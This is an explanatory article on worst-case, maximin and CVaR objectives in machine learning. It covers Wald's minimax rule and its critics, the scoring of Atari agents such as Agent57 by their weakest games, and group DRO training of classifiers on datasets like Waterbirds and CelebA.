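# Worst-case and maximin objectives in training and evaluating AI systems

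## What it means to score a system by its weakest result

A worst-case objective is a rule for training or scoring a system that depends only on the lowest result in a stated set. The set might hold a classifier's accuracy on each of several groups of people, an agent's scores in fifty games, or the outcomes of eight attempts at one job. Most of machine learning uses an average objective, which takes the mean over the set, so high results can offset low ones. Statisticians took up the worst-case idea around 1940, before machine learning was a field. Engineers later built robust optimisation largely on it, and researchers now apply it to image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. Maximin means choosing the option whose lowest payoff is highest. Minimax is the same rule stated in losses, and means choosing the option whose largest loss is smallest.

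### The mean, the minimum and the ground between them

Suppose System A scores 95, 95, 95 and 20 out of 100 on four tasks, and System B scores 70 on all four. A has the higher mean, 76.25 to 70, but B has the higher minimum, 70 to 20. Both rankings are valid. Someone who can hand task 4 to another tool should prefer A, but someone whose work passes through all four tasks in turn should probably prefer B.

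Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, covers the ground between the two rules. It is the mean of the worst stated fraction of outcomes, and the choice of fraction decides who wins:

| Fraction of tasks counted, worst first | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter (the minimum) | 20 | 70 |
| One half | 57.5 | 70 |
| Three quarters | 70 | 70 |
| All (the mean) | 76.25 | 70 |

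Papers define the level of CVaR in opposite directions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies CVaR to rewards and defines it at level α as the mean of the lowest α share of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the plain mean. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) applies it to losses and averages the top 1 − α share, so a level near 1 is close to the worst case. The fairness measure in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) also moves towards the worst case as the level rises, from the average gap across groups at level 0 to the largest gap at level 1. "CVaR at 0.9" can therefore mean something close to the average or something close to the worst case. Some proposals for measuring general intelligence serve a similar purpose with generalised means, another family of formulas that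 includes the mean and the minimum.

### Comparable scales

The minimum of four scores is meaningful only if a 20 on task 4 represents worse performance than a 95 on task 1. Suppose task 4 is very hard, people average 25 on it, and the benchmark's makers decide to report it as a percentage of the human score. A's 20 becomes 80 and B's 70 becomes 280. A's minimum is now 80 and B's is still 70, so A has overtaken B although neither system has changed. The ranking by mean also flips, but in B's favor, with means of 91.25 for A and 122.5 for B.

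However, the two rankings are sensitive to different changes of scale. Adding 60 points to every system's score on task 4 only moves that task's zero. It raises every mean by 15, so the ranking by mean stays the same, but the ranking by minimum reverses, with A at 80 and B at 70. Taking the logarithm of all the original scores preserves their order, so the ranking by minimum stays the same, but the ranking by mean reverses, with A at 4.16 and B at 4.25. Using the mean requires that a point on each task count equally, while using the minimum requires that the same score on different tasks represent comparable levels of performance. For tasks as unlike as translation and chess, the second requirement is not obviously easier to meet.

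The same difficulty occurs in training. In *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2020) normalised several loss functions before training models against the worst of them. Otherwise, a loss with values in the hundreds would always be the worst, whatever the model had learned.

### Wald's rule and its opponent

The mathematician Abraham Wald gave the classic statement of the rule. In Wald (1950), an experimenter must choose a decision procedure without knowing the true state of the world. A procedure's risk in a given state is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the experiments. A minimax procedure is one whose largest risk across all possible states is no greater than that of any other procedure. Wald thought choosing such a procedure was generally reasonable when no prior probabilities over the states exist or the experimenter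 does not know them.

Wald also treated the problem as a game, a connection he first drew in 1945. The experimenter picks the procedure, an opponent called Nature picks the state, and Nature wins whatever the experimenter loses. Wald granted that Nature can hardly be said to want to do harm, but he held that, since the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did.

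Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial, works the rule through a table of three options and five states:

| Option | Payoffs in the five states | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 | 3 | 6.2 |

Maximin selects option 1, while the mean would select option 3. In this version, the decision maker moves first, and Nature then picks the worst state for that choice.

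The difference in means is small here, but it need not be. In another of Sniedovich's tables one option pays 3 in each of ten states, while a rival pays 2 in one state and between 100 and 900 in the other nine, for a mean of 450.2. Maximin selects the 3. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the same complaint in 1951 with a table of two lines:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | 0 |
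| Option 2 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin selects option 2. Arrow replied that Nature does not pick state 2 out of spite, so a gain of 1 there should not outweigh the possibility of 100. In 1961 the statistician Leonard Savage called the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure. Sniedovich is more forgiving and compares the rule to insurance. It gives a low average in exchange for protection against the worst state, and whoever uses it has to show that the protection justifies the low average.

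Savage himself had proposed a fix ten years earlier, which was to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a state is the gap between what it achieved there and the best that any option could have achieved. In Arrow's table, option 1 has regrets of 0 and 1, and option 2 has regrets of 99 and 0, so this rule picks option 1 instead. Regret also helps when no option can succeed. For example, a game level that no agent can solve gives every agent its lowest score but no regret. However, calculating regret requires knowing or estimating the best achievable result in every state.

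Arrow's objection has less force against worst-case scoring of a benchmark than it had against Wald. In Wald's problem, only one state is true and the experimenter does not know which. The four tasks on a benchmark are all real, and a system in general use may well meet every one. Sniedovich illustrates this distinction with the 1857 problem of finding the smallest circle that contains a given set of points. This is a minimax problem without uncertainty, as is the related problem of siting a depot to make the longest journey as short as possible. Scoring by the weakest task is often a problem of this kind. Justifying it then requires an argument that the worst task should count for more than all the rest put together. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi debated this question for whole societies.

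### Worst-case training as a search for weights

A short identity connects the minimum to the average. Give each of K tasks a weight wₖ, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1, and write sₖ for the score on task k. Then

min over tasks of sₖ = min over weights of Σ wₖsₖ.

Let m be the lowest score. Every score is at least m, so every weighted average is too, and putting all the weight on the lowest-scoring task gives exactly m. The lowest score is therefore the smallest possible weighted average. More generally, a weighted sum is linear in the weights, and a linear function reaches its extremes at corners of the permitted set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* also uses this fact. Here, each corner is a weighting that puts everything on one task.

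System A's weighted average is 95 − 75w, where w is the weight on task 4. This average falls from 76.25 when w is 1/4 to 70 when w is 1/3 and 20 when w is 1. System B averages 70 under any weighting. Ranking A above B by weighted average therefore requires judging that task 4 deserves less than a third of the total weight.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) also writes CVaR for groups of data as a worst case over weights, where no group's weight can exceed 1/α times its reference share. With four equal tasks and α = 3/4, the cap is one third, the weight at which A and B tied in the first table. Setting α = 1 fixes every weight at one quarter and gives the mean. Setting α = 1/4 raises the cap to 1, which no longer constrains the weights, and gives the minimum.

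The identity is useful in training because the minimum is awkward to optimise directly. Only the lowest-scoring task affects it at any moment, and which task that is may change from one step to the next. The identity replaces the minimum with a weighted average, which ordinary training methods can handle, and a second problem of choosing the weights. The trainer alternates between adjusting the model to do better on the current weighted average and moving weight towards the tasks where the model does worst. Cortes and colleagues take gradient steps on the model and on the weights, pull both back into their permitted ranges after each step, and return the average of the model's parameters over the whole run. Their proof that this converges assumes convex losses and a convex set of models. Neural networks do not satisfy that assumption, though the procedure still runs on them. The same alternation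 can be used for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst group.

Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax procedure is also the best procedure on average for one particular prior over the states, the "least favourable" one. The probabilities in that prior could serve as fixed weights for training in the usual way. MIT's *Minimax Procedures*, a set of lecture notes, gives the supporting theorem of John von Neumann, by which the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first, provided the sets of states and procedures are finite. The theorem needs randomised choices, however. Suppose that only three models are available and that they score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (40, 40) on two tasks. Maximin over single models picks the third, but no fixed weights would, because under any weighting one of the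 two specialists averages at least 50. Tossing a coin between the specialists gives an expected score of 50 on each task, which beats the generalist's 40, although every toss leaves one task at zero.

### Equal results, unequal results and ties

Worst-case training often ends with several tasks at the same level. Cortes and colleagues show this with two loss curves drawn over a range of models. The larger of the two losses is smallest where the curves cross, which is where the losses are equal. If one task lags and the trainer can move effort to it from a task that is ahead, doing so raises the minimum score until the two scores meet. Suppose a share x of the effort yields a score of 100x on one task and the remainder yields 60(1 − x) on the other. The minimum is highest at x = 0.375, where both tasks score 37.5.

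That holds only if effort can close the gap. If the second task reaches only 50 with all the effort, and the first scores 80 with none, the maximin solution leaves the scores at 80 and 50. Only tasks at the minimum can carry weight in the final worst-case weighting, so the first task carries none.

Because a pure worst-case objective assigns zero weight to results above the minimum, it gives no reason to prefer (80, 50) to (55, 50). It therefore permits levelling down, which means making the better-off result worse without helping the worse-off one. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the solution is unique, no other model does at least as well on every loss and better on one. The same holds if some optimal weighting gives every loss a positive weight. If neither condition holds, two models can tie under the objective even though one is better on some loss and no worse on any other.

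Leximin is the usual way to break ties between systems with the same worst result. It compares their second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on, so it ranks (80, 50) above (55, 50). When the worst results differ, even slightly, leximin gives the same ranking as the minimum, so it ranks (51, 51) above (50, 100).

### What the minimum ranges over

The same formula measures different things depending on the set of results. Across groups, the lowest result is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the defined subset of examples or people where it does worst. Across tasks, it is the lowest score on a benchmark, and across environments, it is an agent's return in the level or physical setting where it does worst. The set can also be users, where the lowest result is that of the least satisfied user, or repeated attempts at one task, where a single failure determines the score.

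Each entry in such a set is usually already an average, which can conceal bad results. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that when a tail risk is computed for each instance and then averaged over instances, a good instance can offset a bad one. Pooling all the losses before taking the tail prevents this. Taking the tail over the mean losses of subgroups, as researchers in fairness and group-robust learning do, protects the subgroups but not the individual members with high losses.

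Dividing the set more finely catches more of these cases but makes the measurement less accurate. If system B's true score is 70 on every task and each reading has some random error, the lowest of four readings will on average be below 70, and the lowest of a hundred will be lower still. Atbir and colleagues encounter a version of this problem in theory. Their guarantee for groups is uninformative once each group contains a single example, so they prove a separate one for that case.

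Any worst-case objective raises three practical questions. The first is whether raising the lowest result makes a system more widely competent or only repairs that one result. Cortes and colleagues report that their models beat the baselines on measures outside the set they had trained on. This is encouraging, but those measures differ more in how they mark a task than in which abilities they test. The second question is what happens to specialisation, since the minimum gives no credit for moving system A from 95 to 99 on the tasks it already does well. The third is how the choice and grouping of tasks can hide a weakness. Dropping task 4 from the benchmark raises A's minimum from 20 to 95, and merging tasks 3 and 4 into one category with a single average raises it to 57.5, even though A is exactly as bad at task 4 as before.

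## Judging a game-playing agent by its worst Atari games

By 2019, the best game-playing agents had results much like System A's, with very high scores on most games and almost nothing on a few. They learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the game's score. Researchers usually tested them on the Arcade Learning Environment, a suite of 57 Atari 2600 games, and summarised each agent by its mean or median score. In *Agent57*, a blog post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) argued that these averages hid failures, and presented an agent designed to cope with the games where earlier agents scored worst as well as the rest.

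### Human-normalised scores and the 5th percentile

Raw scores in Pong and Beam Rider are on quite different scales, so researchers convert each one to a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a person who, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had two hours of play. Random play gets 0%, the human gets 100%, and an agent that does worse than random gets a negative score.

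DeepMind's example has twenty tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight of them, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight, while agent B scores 150% on all twenty.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 240% | 150% |
| Median | 200% | 150% |
| 5th percentile | 0% | 150% |
| Tasks at human level or better | 12 | 20 |

Puigdomènech and colleagues considered B the more general agent, although A scores higher on both averages. They recommended looking at the 5th percentile, the score that the lowest 5% of games fall below. Across 57 games, it lies between the third-lowest and fourth-lowest scores. The percentile only marks where the tail begins, whereas CVaR averages the results in the tail.

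*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the post, compared the new agent with several others, including MuZero and a variant of R2D2. MuZero plans ahead using a learned model of the game. R2D2 is an earlier DeepMind agent with a short-term memory, and the variant had one of Agent57's components added. The last two rows below are derived from the paper's scores for individual games.

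| | Agent57 | R2D2 variant | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| Games above human level | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| 5th percentile | 116.67% | 93.25% | 0.03% |
| Mean of the three lowest games | 109% | 42% | −37% |
| Lowest game | 101% (Skiing) | 3% (Pitfall) | −101% (Skiing) |

MuZero had the highest mean and median but the lowest scores on its worst games. Its 27,469% on Beam Rider alone contributed about 480 percentage points to its mean, while on Venture it did no better than random play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also reported a capped mean, which limits each score to between 0% and 100% before averaging. Agent57 got 100% and MuZero 89.92%. A capped mean reaches 100% only if the score on every game is at least 100%, but a reader who saw a score of nearly 90% could easily miss that MuZero was far below human level on six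 games.

The 5th percentile can hide failures too. The R2D2 variant's 5th percentile was 93.25%, close to the human benchmark, yet that agent scored no points in Pitfall. An agent could fail completely at two of the 57 games and still have a 5th percentile above 100%. Agent57's score above the human benchmark in all 57 games is therefore better evidence of its generality than its 5th percentile.

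The human baseline also affects which game is an agent's worst. In Skiing, the human scored −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect player would get only 108%, and no agent's lowest score across the suite can be higher than that. Skiing is Agent57's lowest game partly because the human played it so well. Using world records as the baseline makes a larger difference. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent called LBC averages 11,236% on the usual scale but only 76.67% when world records count as 100%.

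### Four games that had resisted

Puigdomènech and colleagues named four games on which deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing.

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are hard to explore. A player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward. An agent that tries random actions will almost never find the right sequence, so it usually has no reward to learn from.

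Solaris and Skiing require long-term credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later result. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the total time. The reward depends on that time and arrives only at the end of the run, so an agent that misses an early gate has to connect the mistake with a slightly worse score much later.

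### From Never Give Up to Agent57

Agent57 builds on an earlier DeepMind agent called Never Give Up, which added a reward for novelty to R2D2 to improve its exploration. As Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, describe it, the agent learns from

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward,

where β sets how much novelty counts. The novelty reward combines a short-term and a long-term measure.

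For the short-term measure, the agent stores every state it meets in a memory that it empties at the start of each episode. The reward for reaching a state is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar states already in memory. With ten similar states in memory, a visit earns about a third as much as with one. The agent judges similarity using features from a network trained to work out which action led from one screen to the next. These features tend to leave out anything the agent can't influence, which helps keep it from earning reward by standing still while the scenery changes.

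The long-term measure uses two more networks. The first is random and never changes, and the second learns to predict the first's output on the screens the agent sees. The second network's errors are larger on unfamiliar screens, and they set a factor between 1 and 5 that multiplies the short-term reward. As the game becomes familiar, the factor falls towards 1, but the short-term reward remains, so the agent keeps exploring.

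An agent that always sought novelty would often play badly. Never Give Up therefore trains one network to learn 32 policies, or rules for choosing actions. The weight each policy gives to novelty, β, ranges from 0, where only the game score matters, to 0.3. Because the policies share the network's weights, the score-seeking policy can use what the exploratory ones have learned.

This worked on several hard games but lowered scores on easier ones. The table compares the raw game scores of Never Give Up and a version of R2D2 that used the same loss function.

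| Game | R2D2 | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|
| Pitfall | −3.5 | 8,400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 100,000 |
| Breakout | 838 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 68,700 |

The pattern had exceptions, as Never Give Up gained on Q*bert, an easier game, and lost slightly on Solaris. It was above human level on 51 games, compared with 52 for the original R2D2. Its 5th percentile was higher, at 64% against 50%, but its median was lower, at 1,360% against 1,936%. It fixed some of the old failures but introduced new ones. In Surround, for example, R2D2 played perfectly while Never Give Up played about as well as a random policy.

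In Surround, seeking novelty can conflict with scoring, because trapping the opponent earns a point but restarts the round, while wandering around reveals new states. A single network estimated the value of both rewards badly. Agent57 uses two networks, one for the game reward and one for the novelty reward, and adds their estimates together. With this change, the agent achieved a nearly perfect score in Surround.

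The other main addition was a controller that chooses among the 32 policies. Many copies of the agent play at once, and Never Give Up had assigned policies to them uniformly at random. In Agent57, each copy has a controller that works as follows:

1. Before each episode, it looks up the average game score that each policy has earned recently.
2. It adds a bonus for policies that it has rarely tried.
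3. Half the time it picks the policy with the highest total, and half the time it picks one at random.
4. After the episode, it updates that policy's record with the new score.

The controller uses only recent episodes because the policies change during training. It isn't directly rewarded for novelty, so it favours an exploratory policy only when that policy is scoring well in the game.

Each policy also has its own discount factor γ, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.004%, which is too small to be useful for Skiing. With γ = 0.9999, the weight is about 90%. Using the higher value throughout brought R2D2 to roughly human level on Skiing, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that it also made R2D2 very unstable across the full set of games. The controller removes the need to compromise on a single value.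 On Skiing, it soon settled on a high γ, while on Gravitar and Crazy Climber it started with exploratory policies with a low γ and later moved to ones with a higher γ.

The researchers also doubled the length of the sequences over which the network learns, from 80 steps to 160, which helped most on Solaris.

### The price in experience

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play. The hard exploration games took longer, and Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with two hours for the human.

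Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that needed 390 million frames to pass the human baseline on every game. Among other changes, MEME trains all its policies on every piece of experience and limits how far its value estimates can drift. The 200-fold reduction is a worst-case figure, because it compares how many frames each agent needed to pass the human baseline on its last game. On individual games, the reduction ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. After a billion frames, MEME's 5th percentile score was 119%, slightly above Agent57's, but its median was 1,185%, well below Agent57's 1,933%.

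Both lines of work used the hardest games during development. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including the four that had been hardest for earlier agents, and Never Give Up used Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall to choose some of its settings. This is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but it makes success on those games weaker evidence of how the agents would do on a 58th game that nobody had tuned for.

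### A separate network for every game

The 57 scores come from separately trained networks, one for each game. Kapturowski and colleagues state that MEME "is separately trained on each game" with the same settings, and they suggest a single set of weights for all games as future research. The Agent57 paper is less explicit, but it describes the agent as adapting its exploration to "the particular game it is learning".

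Agent57 showed that one learning method can produce a competent player for each of 57 games without anyone adjusting it by hand for each game. Neither MuZero nor R2D2 had this form of generality. But a high minimum across games is not evidence of a broadly competent player when each score comes from a different network. A program could look up the name of the game and run whichever of Agent57, MuZero and the R2D2 variant had scored best on it. Without learning anything new, this program would have a lowest score of about 104%, compared with Agent57's 101%.

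Separate training also removes most of the conflict between the worst game and the average. If each game has its own network, improving the Skiing player doesn't make the Pong player worse. The games can conflict only through settings that all the runs share. The discount factor would otherwise be one of these, but the controller lets each run choose its own. Agent57 therefore raised its minimum by allowing more specialisation. The researchers used the worst-case objective only to judge the method, while each run was trained to score well in its own game.

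### One agent for many games

More recent work often aims for a single agent that can play many games. *Game-TARS* (2025) points out that DQN, the DeepMind agent that began this line of research, also needed a separate training run for each game, and contrasts it with Gato, which later used one set of weights for many tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines the goal as a single policy with high expected reward across diverse environments and tasks. This rules out a collection of specialists, but expected reward is an average, so a policy could still satisfy the definition by doing very well in most environments and failing in a few.

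Sharing one network also brings back the conflict between games that separate training avoids. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained a single network on eight Atari games. It learned Pong steadily, but its scores on Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed, which the researchers attribute partly to learning signals from simple games overwhelming those from complex ones. Their solution, ScaleZero, routes inputs through different specialised parts of the network. They report that a single ScaleZero model performs on par with agents trained on single tasks, in tests that included 26 Atari games.

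Specialist agents, each trained for a single game, still have an advantage over general-purpose models not built for Atari. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 games. Specialists ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where they were available. Each test of the specialists lasted only 30 seconds, which is too short to test long exploration well.

According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), newer agents that learn a model of their environment can be superhuman across multiple games and still consistently fail at ones that have long been hard, like Montezuma's Revenge.

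The choice of games in a benchmark affects how visible such failures are. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reused score data for eight agents from the Agent57 paper and found 15 of the 57 games on which the agents' ranking was very different from the overall one. A benchmark with more games like those 15 could give a misleading order, and leaving games out can have the same effect. Atari 100k, a popular benchmark that allows only 400,000 frames of training, uses 26 of the games, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for them. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing are not among them. Kapturowski and colleagues had already warned that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games that are easier to explore. ScaleZero's 26 games appear to be the same set. If so, its parity with specialists was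 never tested on those four games, on which specialists had failed for years.

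## Training image and text classifiers for their worst group

Unlike Agent57, which had a separate network for each game, a classifier normally uses one network for every input, so training it to do better on one group can make it worse on others. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained large neural networks for their worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). On two of their three datasets, group DRO made almost no difference until they also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Within three years, other researchers had nearly matched group DRO's results with simpler methods, and sometimes beaten them.

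### Three datasets with misleading cues

In each of the three datasets, a misleading cue usually appears with a particular label. Sagawa and colleagues defined one group for each combination of label and cue.

| Dataset | Training examples | Label | Misleading cue | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 56 waterbirds on land |
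| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Second sentence follows, contradicts or does neither | A negation word in the second sentence | 1,521 pairs where it follows despite a negation word |

The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

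In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, about 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so a network can do well on average by treating a man's face as a sign of dark hair. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. When the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", it contradicts the first 76% of the time, partly because of how crowdworkers wrote the pairs.

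The smallest group is often, but not always, the hardest. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found that a network with ordinary training got 80.4% accuracy on the smallest MultiNLI group. Its lowest accuracy was 67.9%, on pairs where the second sentence has a negation word but neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

### How group DRO trains a network

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average, so a network can neglect them at little cost. Group DRO instead minimises

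max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g).

As in other worst-case training, the algorithm updates the group weights and the network in turn. In its simplest form, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Calculate the network's loss on that example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
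3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, with a larger adjustment if the group's weight is higher.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 25% each, η is 0.1, and the loss is 0.1 on three groups and 1.0 on the fourth. If the losses did not change, the fourth group's weight would rise to about 45% after ten updates of every group and to 97% after fifty. In practice, the network improves on the fourth group as that group's weight grows, so the loss there falls and the weights shift more slowly.

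An earlier algorithm for group DRO switched at each step to whichever group had the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that algorithm unstable in some settings, and the gradual update was meant to fix the instability. The update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

### What happens when the network fits everything

Sagawa and colleagues started with networks pretrained on large general datasets. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. They trained each network on its task with standard settings, with a strong penalty on large parameters, or for only a few passes through the data. The table gives the test accuracies in percent.

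| Setting | Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
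| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Both methods had reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. When every group's training loss is close to zero, the worst-case objective, which is the largest of those losses, has almost no room to improve. The factor exp(η × loss) in the algorithm is then about 1, so the group weights hardly change. The network still failed on new examples from the small groups, but the training loss did not reflect those failures.

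The remedy was stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The first form was a much larger penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The network could no longer get every training example right, and ordinary training and group DRO led to different mistakes. On Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of its worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with group DRO on Waterbirds, and 37.8% and 86.7% on CelebA.

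These gaps exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because the strong penalty also made ordinary training much worse for the small groups. Without that penalty, ordinary training reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 41.1% on the worst CelebA group. Group DRO with the penalty still beat those results by about 25 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA.

The second form of regularisation was early stopping. The image networks trained for one pass through the data and BERT for three. Early stopping worked on all three datasets, including MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty had not helped. Average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than with ordinary training stopped at the same time. On Waterbirds, it was also 4.1 points lower than with ordinary training run to the end.

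Average accuracy should fall somewhat. The reported average for Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so a network that relies less on the background loses a cue that usually works. Relying on the background is a form of specialisation that helps when new images resemble the training set but hurts when they don't.

### The adjustment for small groups

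Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. A small group's training loss is therefore an optimistic estimate of its test loss. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

adjusted loss = training loss + C/√n

Here, n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by testing several values on a validation set (labelled data set aside for this purpose). On Waterbirds, the best value was C = 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to the loss of the largest, which has 3,498 images. The smallest group therefore counts as worse than the largest until its training loss is about 0.23 below the largest group's.

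With the adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the worst group gained only 1.1 points. When the adjustment was too large, at C = 4, the small Waterbirds groups did better at the expense of the larger ones. The best settings overall gave worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI.

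All of these experiments assume that someone has identified the misleading cue and labelled it in every training example. Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO with labels that were only roughly right. On CelebA, they replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still got 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels. The method can therefore tolerate some error in the groups, if those groups are related to the real cue.

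### Balancing the data instead

A simpler approach is to balance the groups before training starts, either by drawing examples from every group equally often or by discarding examples until all groups are the same size. Sagawa and colleagues tried equal sampling and got worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, all lower than with group DRO.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with the same search budget for each method. It tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracies.

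| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA here, compared with 47.8% in the best result Sagawa and colleagues reported for it in 2019. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage on that dataset therefore came from how they had tuned ordinary training.

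Discarding data did about as well as group DRO on both image datasets, although it used only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. A pass through the remaining data took about 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggested that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data make poor use of it.

MultiNLI was the clear exception. Only about 7% of its training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the cue is a mild problem. Equalising the groups leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs, so the network loses much other useful evidence. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO did better because it can give the small groups only as much extra weight as they need.

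### Why reweighting can fail

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explained mathematically why reweighting training examples can ultimately have no effect. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is the technical name for ordinary training. Their theory covers group DRO and any other method that repeatedly reweights the examples and minimises the weighted average loss.

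The simplest case is a linear regression model with more parameters than training examples, trained to minimise squared error. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters, and the weights on the examples affect only the size of those multiples. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one parameter setting reachable by these steps fits every label. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore produces the same model as ordinary training.

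The researchers illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same model. The researchers extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared error and showed that a small penalty on the parameters doesn't help. The penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found in their experiments.

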